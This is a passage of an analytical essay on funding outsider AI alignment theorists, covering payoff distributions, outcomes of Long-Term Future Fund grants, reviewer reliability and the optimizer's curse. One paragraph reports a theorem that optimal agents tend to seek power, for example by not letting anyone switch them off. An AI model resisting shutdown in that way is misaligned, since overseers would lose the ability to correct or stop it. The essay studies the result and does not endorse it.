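Later venture capital data are similarly skewed. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, followed American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. Many of the outcomes were guesses. Kerr et al. assumed, for instance, that acquisitions with no reported price returned 1.5 times the cost, but they got much the same result under a wide range of other assumptions.

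Citations are spread far more evenly than money. Newman's figure for scientific papers published in 1981 corresponds to a tail index of 2.04 among papers with at least 100 citations. At that index, the top 1% of those papers would have about a tenth of the group's citations. Silverberg and Verspagen found an index of 3 to 5 for patent citations.

### Does alignment theory resemble any of these?

Nobody has measured the payoffs of alignment theory, and the case for long shots depends on whether they are distributed more like patent royalties or like citations. If they are like royalties, a funder should care about little except the extreme successes. If they are like citations, most of the value lies in good but unspectacular work, and a funder could do well by backing people who reliably produce it.

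Citations probably understate how much papers differ in value. If value rises with the square of citations, so that a paper with ten times as many citations is worth a hundred times as much, the tail index for scientific papers halves from 2.04 to 1.02, close to that of start-ups. But nobody knows whether value rises that steeply, and a theory with few readers may matter more than a popular one.

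To be useful, a theory also has to be sound, and the people building AI systems have to adopt it in time. Scherer and colleagues tested a similar series of stages and found that it did not produce heavy tails on its own. They used figures that the economist Edwin Mansfield had collected on research projects at 16 companies. Of these projects, 57% met their technical goals, 65% of the successful ones reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27%. They then simulated 156 firms whose chances varied around these averages and which all pursued a prize of the same size. The top tenth earned only 24% of the profits, which suggests that extreme skew requires prizes that differ greatly in size.

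For alignment theory, the chain from grant to adoption mainly makes hits rarer. If 1% of grants lead to an important and sound theory, and AI developers adopt one in five of those theories in time, the hit rate is 0.2%.

The measured samples had also passed a filter that outsiders have not. The owners of the German patents thought them worth renewal fees for 18 years, and venture capitalists had picked the start-ups from a much larger pool of applicants. A funder of outsider theorists should therefore expect a larger share of grants to produce nothing than in these samples.

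Hits-based giving doesn't require a Pareto tail. If 1% of grants succeed and every success is worth the same, the top 1% still produce all the value. The tail matters because it makes V hard to estimate. After three modest hits, a funder can't tell whether the fourth will be a thousand times larger. Spreading the money across many grants doesn't solve this problem. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that a technology programme must often support many projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success, and that its total return will be unpredictable even then.

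### What a hundred failures show

If a funder makes n grants, each with an independent chance p of a hit, the chance of no hits is (1 − p)^n.

| True hit rate | No hit in 100 grants | No hit in 300 grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 55% |

At the illustrative costs and values for the $30,000 grant, a 1% hit rate almost breaks even, while a 0.2% rate returns less than a fifth of the full cost. A hundred grants are not enough to distinguish these rates reliably. The chance that all hundred fail is 82% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher one, so a hundred failures favour the lower rate by only about 2.2 to 1. A funder who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now put 69% on the lower one, which is a weak reason to close the programme. A single hit among the hundred would have favoured the higher rate by about the same factor.

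Three hundred failures in a row would favour the lower rate by about 11 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take more than 370, at a full cost of about $20 million. If the LTFF has spent $4 million to $5 million on outsider theorists over its life, that would have paid for roughly 150 grants of $30,000. Even if none of those grants had been a hit, the results would favour the lower rate by only about 3.3 to 1.

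These figures assume that the funder recognises a hit when it happens. A theory may take years to prove useful. If only half the hits are visible so far, the evidence from a hundred apparent failures shrinks to about 1.5 to 1.

### Can a hits-based record be tested?

A hits-based funder predicts that most of its grants will fail, so a run of failures doesn't contradict the prediction. After a hundred failures, it can also lower its estimate of the hit rate from 1% to 0.2% and raise its estimate of the average hit from $10 million to $50 million, which leaves the expected value unchanged. With heavy-tailed payoffs, nobody can show that the $50 million is wrong. On this argument, no record of failure, however long, could refute the funder's estimate of expected value.

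In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford worried that hits-based giving with poor selection would amount to random giving, and that its famous successes might reflect survivorship bias. One test he suggested was to find the biggest hits of the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and ask whether they justified all the money the foundations had spent. He offered $1,500 for an answer, later raised it to $2,000, and found a volunteer. In August 2017 he reported that the project wasn't feasible in that form because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000. A funder can make its own record testable by publishing its failures along with its successes.

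A success doesn't establish a funder's hit rate either. If 20 funders each make 50 grants with a 0.2% hit rate, there is an 86% chance that at least one funder has a hit. A funder with one hit in 50 would probably publicize how it chose its grants, but its observed rate of 2% would be ten times the true rate.

Venture capital illustrates this difficulty. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, studied 8,249 investors and 26,522 start-ups. They replaced each investor's choices with random draws from deals of the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to achieve very high returns, and even the best performers did no better than the luckiest random portfolios would be expected to do. The real portfolios were slightly less likely to contain only failures. The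 random draws came from companies that some investor had already funded, so we can learn little from the result about whether investors can reject hopeless applicants, which is a large part of funding unknown theorists.

A funder can better answer the argument from failure by tracking results that arrive earlier and more often than hits. For example, other researchers may use the theorist's definitions, an independent funder may pay for more work, or the theorist may show clearly that an idea fails. Suppose 20% of grants in a good programme produce such a result within two years, against 5% in a bad one. Ten grants without any such result would then be 5.6 times as likely in a bad programme as in a good one, which is stronger evidence than a hundred grants without a hit.

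These signs are useful only if they correlate with real value. Knicker and colleagues measured a start-up's success by the size of its next funding round relative to the current one, scoring it zero if no new round came within three years. They note that this treats a company that no longer needs outside money as a failure. A theorist who takes a university job and stops applying for grants would look like a failure for the same reason. Conversely, a renewal from the original funder mainly shows that the funder still likes its own choice.

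Judging work by whether other researchers use it has a different weakness. If the established groups share a mistaken approach, they may ignore the one outsider who has seen why it is mistaken, and a funder who counts citations will drop that person first. Citation counts also have a thinner tail than financial returns, which makes them easier to average but means they may miss the extreme successes that are supposed to justify the other grants.

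Judgments of a clear negative result depend less on which approaches are fashionable, because even someone who doubted an approach from the start can check an argument that it fails. To make that possible, the theorist has to say at the start what would count as failure, and the funder has to write down how many such results it expects before seeing any.

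## How often do outsiders produce something that matters?

The LTFF's managers published no such predictions when they funded theorists in 2019. Finding out how those grants turned out requires looking at what the recipients have published since and whether anyone uses it.

### The theorists of 2019

Alex Zhu, who recommended the April 2019 grants to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, described all three as doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague concepts precise enough to reason with. Kunapuli wanted to understand how a system can explore without doing irreversible damage. In his application, quoted by EA Funds, he pointed out that most mutations neither kill the organism nor bring down its ecosystem, although both are so complex that one would expect them to be fragile. He hoped that studying this robustness would clarify what safe exploration means for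 an AI system. He had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months at an AI hardware start-up he had co-founded.

None of the three seems to have published a theory that other alignment researchers now build on, but they may have produced useful unpublished results. MIRI's promised assessment of their work does not appear to be public. Kunapuli, for example, might have concluded after four months that studying ecosystems does little to help AI designers, and told MIRI so privately. That would be a reasonable return on $30,000.

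The three are not among the named recipients in the Long-Term Future Fund's lists for August 2019 and May 2021, but the lack of a second grant doesn't tell us much either. Adam Gleave, a manager of the fund, said in a question session that he expected it not to renew most of its grants, since many paid for a career change or a single project (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

Alex Turner, the fourth theorist in the April round, is much easier to follow. He was teaching to pay for his doctorate, and the $30,000 was meant to free him for research. He was barely an outsider, because he had already worked with DeepMind's safety team on impact measures. Oliver Habryka doubted that impact measures were the right direction but backed Turner because of how he worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory appears. He had also started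 on open problems long before finishing the usual reading.

The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in 2021. His best-known result from those years is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), written with four co-authors. The paper proves that in a broad class of simple decision problems, most possible goals make it optimal to keep many options open, for example by not letting anyone switch the agent off. Turner has since warned against applying a theorem about optimal agents to the systems that training produces. He moved on to experiments that steer language models by changing their internal activations, and joined Google DeepMind. Habryka's doubts about the theory look justified, since impact measures never became a leading approach to alignment, but his decision to fund Turner also looks justified given Turner's later work.

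The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report describes two more grants of the same kind. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT, received $20,000 to find better ways of describing complex systems at several scales at once. He and his adviser, Yaneer Bar-Yam, later published a formal definition of complexity that depends on scale, which is close to what Siegenfeld had proposed. The definition doesn't seem to have had much influence on alignment research. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had impressed MIRI enough to be offered an internship, received $30,000, meant to last about a year and a half, to study self-reference with category theory. Four years later he co-founded a research group called Timaeus, but it was based on a different theory.

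The fund paid John Wentworth and Daniel Demski in November, bringing the total to eight theorists and $230,000. Wentworth and Turner are widely known in the field today, and Gietelink Oldenziel helped start an organisation that is also widely known. There is little public evidence that the other five theorists' work affected alignment research.

### Sempere's retrospective

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is an outside assessment of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, which had had at least two years to show results. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient, and mostly did not contact anyone. His sample covers grants of every kind, including videos, workshops and community centres.

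| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%. His table supports a slightly higher figure, since the top two rows contain 48% of the grants and about 40% of the money. Without the six grants he couldn't judge, the rate is 65%. Those six averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so more than a third of the money went to projects whose results he couldn't establish.

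He first took the missing information as a sign of failure, then changed his mind. When he followed up on some of the grantees he lacked information about, he found they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to interpret or hard to find. Theorists' work is especially likely to be like this.

None of these percentages can serve as p, the chance of a hit, because Sempere measured each project against what one could have expected of it. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that nobody knew whether the videos produced any researchers or donors. A rationalist community centre in Moscow counted as a success because it survived and moved its events online. By the same standard, a theorist who delivers a promised paper has succeeded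 even if nobody uses it. If 48% of grants succeed in Sempere's sense and 1% are hits, then about one success in 48 is a hit.

Sempere kept his grant-by-grant notes private because negative public reviews could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and some of those reviews might be mistaken. So we can't tell how he rated Kunapuli, Srinivasan or Girardo. Their grants may not be in his sample, since he skipped five over perceived conflicts of interest.

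His most useful finding here is that grantees with experience of the work they proposed seem to have done significantly better. He suggests a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from 23 grants of very different kinds. The model also has the drawback of favouring people who can afford to work unpaid, but it fits the best-known cases in alignment theory rather well.

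### Following the candidates for a hit

The fund's managers disagreed about how often people working alone do great research. Gleave thought it was hard to do, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers. A reader objected that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no mentors in the field either, and called this a proof of concept. Their example shows that such people exist, but we can't infer how common they are, because nobody counted the would-be founders who failed.

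John Wentworth is the strongest candidate from the LTFF's list. When the fund first paid him, $30,000 in November 2019, he had no post at an alignment group, though leading researchers already knew his work. He received another $35,000 in 2021 to develop tools for testing his natural abstraction hypothesis. Later that year the fund's managers referred him to a private funder, who was to pay $50,000 for six months of open-ended research. The first, exploratory grant was about a quarter of the $115,000 total.

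The hypothesis is that very different minds, human or artificial, tend to learn the same high-level concepts because the world can be summarized well in only a few ways. If that is true, an AI system trained on the world should contain something close to our concept of a tree or a person, and its designers could refer to that concept when specifying its goals. Otherwise, they may be trying to instruct a system that shares none of their concepts.

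Part of the later theory, which Wentworth developed with David Lorell, has a short proof. Take two parts of a system, X and Y, and a summary S with two properties. Once one knows S, learning X tells one nothing more about Y, and one can work out S from X alone or from Y alone. Now suppose another observer uses a different summary, T, which also makes X and Y independent. Because S is a function of X and also a function of Y, the uncertainty about S that remains after learning T can't exceed the information that X and Y still share:

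H(S | T) = I(S ; S | T) ≤ I(X ; Y | T) = 0

So the second observer can work out S from T. If T also has both properties, each observer can translate the other's summary without loss. Two long series of tosses of the same biased coin come close to meeting the conditions. The bias explains everything the two series have in common, and either series is enough to estimate it well. The conditions hold only approximately because no finite series reveals the bias perfectly, and much of the harder mathematics concerns which results still hold in such cases.

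A reader can check the inequality in a few minutes. It does not establish whether neural networks learn summaries of this sort, or whether the match would still help once a system became much more capable than its designers. Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner reviewed the research programme in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and found that its theorems did not yet support all of its main claims and that there were few experiments. Their long, critical review is also evidence that the programme was influential, since researchers rarely put so much effort into ideas they consider unimportant.

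The most enthusiastic judgments come from people who paid for the work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report credits Wentworth with influencing top safety researchers and moving the field forward, and four of the six managers gave his renewal the highest possible score. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes a $45,000 grant for someone to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka evaluated the grant, knew little about the apprentice, and relied on his own opinion of Wentworth. These managers had read a great deal of alignment research and risked more money on their view, but they were also partly endorsing their own earlier choice.

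The effect of Wentworth's first grant is hard to determine. He was publishing before he received it, so some of the work would probably have appeared anyway, but more slowly. A counterfactual share of about 0.5, the figure used in the illustrative calculation, seems reasonable for him.

**Steven Byrnes** came from further outside. He was a working physicist who studied alignment in his spare time and posted his ideas online. Grant money let him do this full-time in 2021, and the next year he became a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a science non-profit. He studies how learning and motivation work in the brain and what that implies for the safety of AI built on similar principles. Other alignment researchers read and debate his work widely. Its eventual value depends heavily on whether anyone builds AI of that kind, so any figure for V is even more speculative than usual. The grant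 seems to have paid for about a year of full-time work before an institution was ready to employ him, which is close to the ideal use of an exploratory grant. He is not among the named recipients in the LTFF's 2019 or May 2021 lists, so adding him to that fund's hits would require adding other funders' failures too.

**Timaeus** started in 2023 as a small group applying singular learning theory to alignment. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, had already developed the theory over many years to explain how statistical models behave when many parameter settings give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks.

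In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the penalty for complexity grows with the number of data points n as (d/2) log n. Watanabe showed that in a singular model the penalty is λ log n, where λ, the learning coefficient, can be much smaller than d/2. λ measures how fast the volume of good solutions shrinks as the required accuracy increases. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, but its predictions depend only on the product ab, and the correct product is zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then perfect, and λ is 1/2. If the model were ordinary, with only one correct setting of a and b, λ would be d/2, which is 1. Researchers at Timaeus estimated a local version of λ in small language models during training, and used its changes to identify stages in which the models reorganised.

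Timaeus's founders had research backgrounds. Daniel Murfet was a university mathematician, and others had trained in physics. Their early funding was roughly $140,000 through individual regrantors on Manifund, a modest sum but larger than a single exploratory grant. By 2026, according to FutureSearch, a company that publishes forecasts, Timaeus had merged into Resolution, a larger non-profit formerly called Sequent. Researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute founded Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If that is right, people with other options have committed their careers to the approach and institutions have funded it substantially, though a hiring target is not evidence that the theory makes any AI system safer.

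The LTFF could claim a little of the credit because it had supported Gietelink Oldenziel in 2019. The claim is weak because he had proposed to work on something else, the money should have run out by 2021, and Timaeus had other founders and funders. If the grant kept him in the field for those four years, it contributed something to the result, but 5% of the credit might be generous.

A grant that leads to a career but no important theory is more common than any of these cases. Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate on distributed computing, received $60,000 from the LTFF in 2021 for a year of independent work. Part of his plan was to define what it means for a system to have a goal. Gleave doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition that everybody accepted, but thought the attempt could reveal hidden assumptions. Shimi had about an hour a week with Evan Hubinger, a researcher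 at MIRI. He wanted a job at an organisation and later found one. A funder could be content with that outcome, but its value would not make up for dozens of failed grants.

### Outsiders in other sciences

Other fields offer larger samples. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could submit a solution for a prize. More than 12,000 scientists took part. The further a person's field was from the problem's field, the more likely they were to submit a winning solution. Women, whom the paper treats as further from the scientific establishment, did significantly better than men.

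An earlier paper on the same problems, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), reports that the outsiders solved 49 of them, or 29.5%. That is impressive, since the companies' own laboratories had failed on these problems. The rate per person was much lower, at about one solved problem for every 245 scientists involved, or 0.4%. Many of those scientists probably spent only a few hours on a problem, so the figure doesn't translate into a rate per grant. It does show that a method can be very good at finding answers even when almost everyone who takes part fails.

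In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied how fields in the life sciences changed after 452 eminent researchers died prematurely. After a death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the researcher published markedly more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that leader is alive.

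This study is the most encouraging evidence available for someone who thinks a few institutions have set the direction of alignment theory. If leading figures discourage competing ideas even in biology, where experiments can settle disputes, they may do so more in a field with few experiments. But the newcomers in the study were mostly working scientists with training, laboratories and publications. They were outsiders to a subfield, as Murfet was to alignment. The study provides no evidence about people who have never done research in any field, who are outsiders in a much stronger sense.

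Amateur mathematics more closely resembles the applications that funders dread. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. By 2016, the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger had listed 116 claimed proofs. Some claim to prove that P equals NP and others that it doesn't, which means many must be wrong. Experts have accepted none of them.

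On its own, a record of no successes in 116 attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 2.5%. Nobody believes the rate is near that high, because the best people in the field have failed to solve the problem for decades and know why many simple approaches can't work. Not everyone on the list was a crank. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a proof that leading mathematicians took seriously. They found fundamental gaps in it within about a week.

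### A solved problem and a proposed theory

Alignment theory lacks a quick way to check outsiders' work. P versus NP has an exact statement, so a proof either works or contains a mistake that an expert can point to. An InnoCentive problem comes from a company that knows what it needs and can test a submission in a laboratory. The company can receive thousands of bad ideas and still benefit, because a good one is easy to recognise, whoever sent it. Prizes for alignment theory are meant to gain the same advantage.

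Someone who proposes a theory of alignment usually has to choose the problem as well as the answer. Turner's theorem is correct, but researchers still disagree about how far it applies to real systems, because they disagree about whether its definitions match the world. More rigour or more careful refereeing would not settle that dispute.

Outsiders on InnoCentive bring ways of thinking from other fields, and that benefit may well carry over to alignment. Kunapuli tried this with biology and Girardo with category theory. But alignment lacks InnoCentive's easy test for picking out the one useful idea. To become a hit, a theory has to be good, and someone influential has to notice that it is.

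Recognition is hard to get even for established theorists, and harder for people working alone. FutureSearch forecasts whether recognised outside groups will adopt or fund the work of various AI safety projects, including that of Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher who has raised roughly $52,000 through Manifund. FutureSearch considers him capable and sees the need for someone else to adopt his results as the main constraint. After comparing his case with the rest of the field, it slightly lowered its estimates at every level of funding, because strict tests of adoption screen out many projects.

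### A range for p

The answer depends on what counts as a hit. As before, a hit is a result worth about $10 million. Finding an unusually good researcher can count, even if their first theory fails.

Excluding Turner, seven of the eight theorists from 2019 were outsiders. If Wentworth is the only hit, the rate is one in seven, or 14%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 58%, so the sample rules out almost nothing. The estimate is also biased upward, since 2019 attracts attention partly because the fund found Wentworth that year.

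The fund's whole history gives a better but rougher denominator. The LTFF made about 150 grants to outsider theorists, by the earlier estimate, but the number could be half that if its applicants became more conventional after 2019, as seems likely. For the numerator, Wentworth is one plausible success, and it would be surprising if there were no others, less famous or not yet recognised.

| Number of hits | Out of 75 grants | Out of 150 grants |
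|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Wentworth's work might also turn out to be worth far less than $10 million, in which case the fund may have had no hits. With no hits in 150 grants, the estimated rate would still be about 0.3%, using a standard small-sample correction that adds half a success to the count. The 4.0% in the table requires both a low count of grants and two hits that nobody has yet identified, so it seems fair to adjust it downward.

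A defensible range for p is therefore 0.3% to 3%, with about 1% as a central guess. The illustrative break-even probability for a $30,000 grant, 1.08%, is close to that guess. Someone who thinks Wentworth's influence reflects a small community's taste more than real progress will prefer the lower end, while someone who thinks the field has overlooked several good theorists will prefer the upper end.

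The range applies only to people whom a funder has chosen after reading their work and asking others about them. If a funder accepts one applicant in 20 and the rejected ones contain no hits, the chance for an applicant picked at random is 20 times lower, between 0.015% and 0.15%. The range also counts both people and theories as hits. For a funder who cares only about theories that AI developers will use, the one-in-five adoption rate assumed earlier lowers the range for selected people to between 0.06% and 0.6%, even if every hit is an important theory.

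p also varies among funded outsiders. Wentworth, Byrnes and Turner had all written publicly for long enough before their first grants that knowledgeable readers could form an opinion of them. Together with Sempere's finding about experience, this suggests a p of perhaps 1% to 3% for an outsider whose earlier work has drawn serious responses from researchers. For someone with an attractive proposal and no other writing to read, p is probably closer to 0.3%, and even that assumes the funder can tell an attractive proposal from a merely confident one.

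## Can a reviewer tell which long shot to back?

The central guess of 1% applies to outsiders whom a funder has picked from a much larger pool. Suppose one proposal in 500 is promising, meaning that a perfectly informed reviewer would want to back it, and a real reviewer passes 80% of the promising proposals and 5% of the rest. Out of every 500 proposals, the reviewer then passes an average of 0.8 promising ones and 25 others, so about 3.1% of the proposals that pass are promising.

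If every promising proposal became a hit, 3.1% would be nearly three times the illustrative break-even probability of 1.08%, but some promising proposals fail. If one in three becomes a hit, a proposal that passes has a 1.04% chance of being one, and the $30,000 grant falls just short of breaking even. If only one in ten does, the chance is 0.31%, far below break-even. The one-in-three rate implies that about 0.07% of all applicants are future hits, which is within the range suggested by the LTFF's record.

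Mistakes about weak proposals matter more than mistakes about promising ones. Catching every promising proposal would raise the 3.1% only to 3.9%, while halving the share of weak proposals that get through would raise it to 6.0%.

### How far reviewers agree

Nobody seems to have measured how well reviewers pick out promising alignment theories. The closest evidence comes from science funding, and most of it is about whether reviewers agree with each other.

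In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Scott Alexander describes the first ACX Grants round. He had 656 applications and little idea how to judge the biology, so he recruited five people who knew more, including a graduate student who commented on his blog and somebody he had met at a party. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, while his guesses correlated with theirs at 0.15. (At 1, two people's ratings rise and fall in step, and at 0 they are unrelated.) The five evidently saw something he couldn't. Yet three proposals got the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest from another. Some of these disagreements were about the science. In others, one evaluator liked what an idea would let people do with viruses, while another was afraid of people doing it.

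Larger studies usually report *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from reviewers' quirks or chance. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers rated 25 applications in a close copy of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process and showed no agreement about quality.

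That result is easy to overinterpret, because all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant peer review* that leaving out weak proposals can make agreement disappear. Across 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.37 to 0.43, depending on the statistical method. Among the best fifth of applications, the estimate could easily be zero.

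In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists score 48 proposals. They estimated that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. NIH had eventually funded all 48 projects, so these figures probably understate reliability for a pool of mixed quality. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, covering applications of every quality. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of all the reviews an application received, typically three to five.

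We can use these figures for a rough check on the reviewer who passes 80% of promising proposals and 5% of the rest. We assume that true merit and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, that "promising" means the best 0.2% of proposals, and that the funder passes the top-scoring 5%.

| Reliability of the score | Promising proposals that pass | Chance that a passed proposal is promising |
|---|---|---|
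| 0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 3.2% |

So the assumed screen needs a reliability of about 0.5. Two of the Norwegian funders reached that level, with averages of 3.5 and 4.6 reviews per application. At a reliability of 0.2, about two in three promising proposals would have to become hits for the $30,000 grant to break even. If one in three did, as assumed above, the grant's chance of producing a hit would be about 0.5%, half of what it needs.

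The table is also a best case, because it treats whatever reviewers agree on as true merit.

Reviewers agree more about which applications are bad than about which are good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is due to chance, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one. Still, the gap fits Erosheva's result and suggests that a funder can reject hopeless theories with some confidence but will struggle to rank the rest.

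Hiring specialists may help less than expected. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more, although the researchers had predicted they would agree more. Reviewers with a duty to study the application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Differences in how strict or lenient reviewers were explained very little of the disagreement, so training them to use the scale the same way would not remove much of it.

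### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewers can agree and all be wrong. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, which is no better than chance. The LTFF's managers chose their April 2019 grants through independent voting and consensus discussion, so only the votes they cast before talking could show how far they agreed without influencing each other.

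Forscher's reviewers agreed most in their ratings of the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which different people can do consistently whether or not the counts predict good science. An outsider has no publications or past grants to count.

Testing the accuracy of reviewers' scores requires comparing them with what the research later produced. Danielle Li and Leila Agha did this for NIH grants and found that better scores went with more citations and patents, as *Does peer review choose the best science?* explains for students. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall then looked only at grants with scores in the top fifth and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly (*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*).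 Both studies cover only funded projects, so neither can show how many good ideas the reviewers turned away, which is the error a hits-based funder most wants to know about.

### The penalty for novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team counted the keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

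In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about one point between the most distant and the closest evaluator. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, the experiment shows that closeness itself caused the lower scores. It can't show that novelty itself did, because novelty can't be assigned at random. The researchers controlled for the author's record and the proposal's length, references and topic, but they concede that very novel ideas may simply be worse on average.

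*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found that reviewers similarly disliked risk. On a scale where 1 is best, a standard proposal averaged 1.95. The average worsened to 2.78 when the investigator looked risky, to 3.49 when the approach did, and to 4.03 when both did. An outsider with a new theory of alignment is risky in both ways.

How much this penalty hurts outsiders depends on what their theories compete against. If a funder compares the theories only with each other, a penalty that falls on all of them equally doesn't change their ranking. At the LTFF, they had to meet the same threshold as stipends for students in well-known programmes, so a point or two would have decided whether they were funded. But adding all the points back would be a mistake if some of the penalty reflects a real difference in quality.

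### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased reviewer will overrate the proposals they rank highest. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. A proposal can rank first because it is good or because the reviewer happened to overestimate it, and picking the highest estimate selects for both.

Let m be the average true value of all the proposals, and s the estimate for one of them. If values and errors follow bell curves, the best guess at the proposal's true value is

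m + k × (s − m), where k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are independent, the factor k is again the reliability. Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates is the same formula with m = 0, τ = 1 and σ = X.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals whose expected benefits average $20,000, with a standard deviation of $25,000. Three reviewers together estimate each one with an error of $50,000, so k is 0.2. The highest of the 100 estimates will be around $160,000, but the proposal that received it is worth about $48,000 on average, less than the full cost of $54,200. With 12 reviewers, the error halves and k rises to 0.5. The highest estimate then falls to about $109,000, and the average true value of the proposal that received it rises to about $64,000, not counting the cost of the extra reviewing.

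Shrinking every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. But reviewers know less about outsiders, so their estimates for outsiders should shrink more. If k is 0.5 for a known researcher and 0.2 for a stranger, an estimate of $100,000 for the researcher becomes $60,000, and one of $160,000 for the stranger becomes $48,000. The stranger now ranks below the researcher, even though no one is biased. The funder has to get better information about the stranger to change that.

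### When the best score means the least

If true values and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, a higher score always means a higher expected value. That stops being true if reviewers occasionally make enormous mistakes. In the table, true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The middle column assumes that errors follow the same bell curve as true values. The right-hand column assumes that they follow a Cauchy distribution, which puts half of all errors within one unit of zero but has very heavy tails.

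| Score | Expected true value, bell-curve errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column, a proposal that scores 2 is a better bet than one that scores 10. True values of 10 practically never occur, but errors of 10 occasionally do, so a score of 10 is almost certainly the result of an error, and a reviewer can learn little about the proposal from it.

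Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a general version in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people select hard on it. Thomas and Kwa assume that value and error are independent and that someone accepts only options that score above a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and the value a light one, the average value of the accepted options falls back to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If the value has the heavier tail, a very high score still indicates high value.

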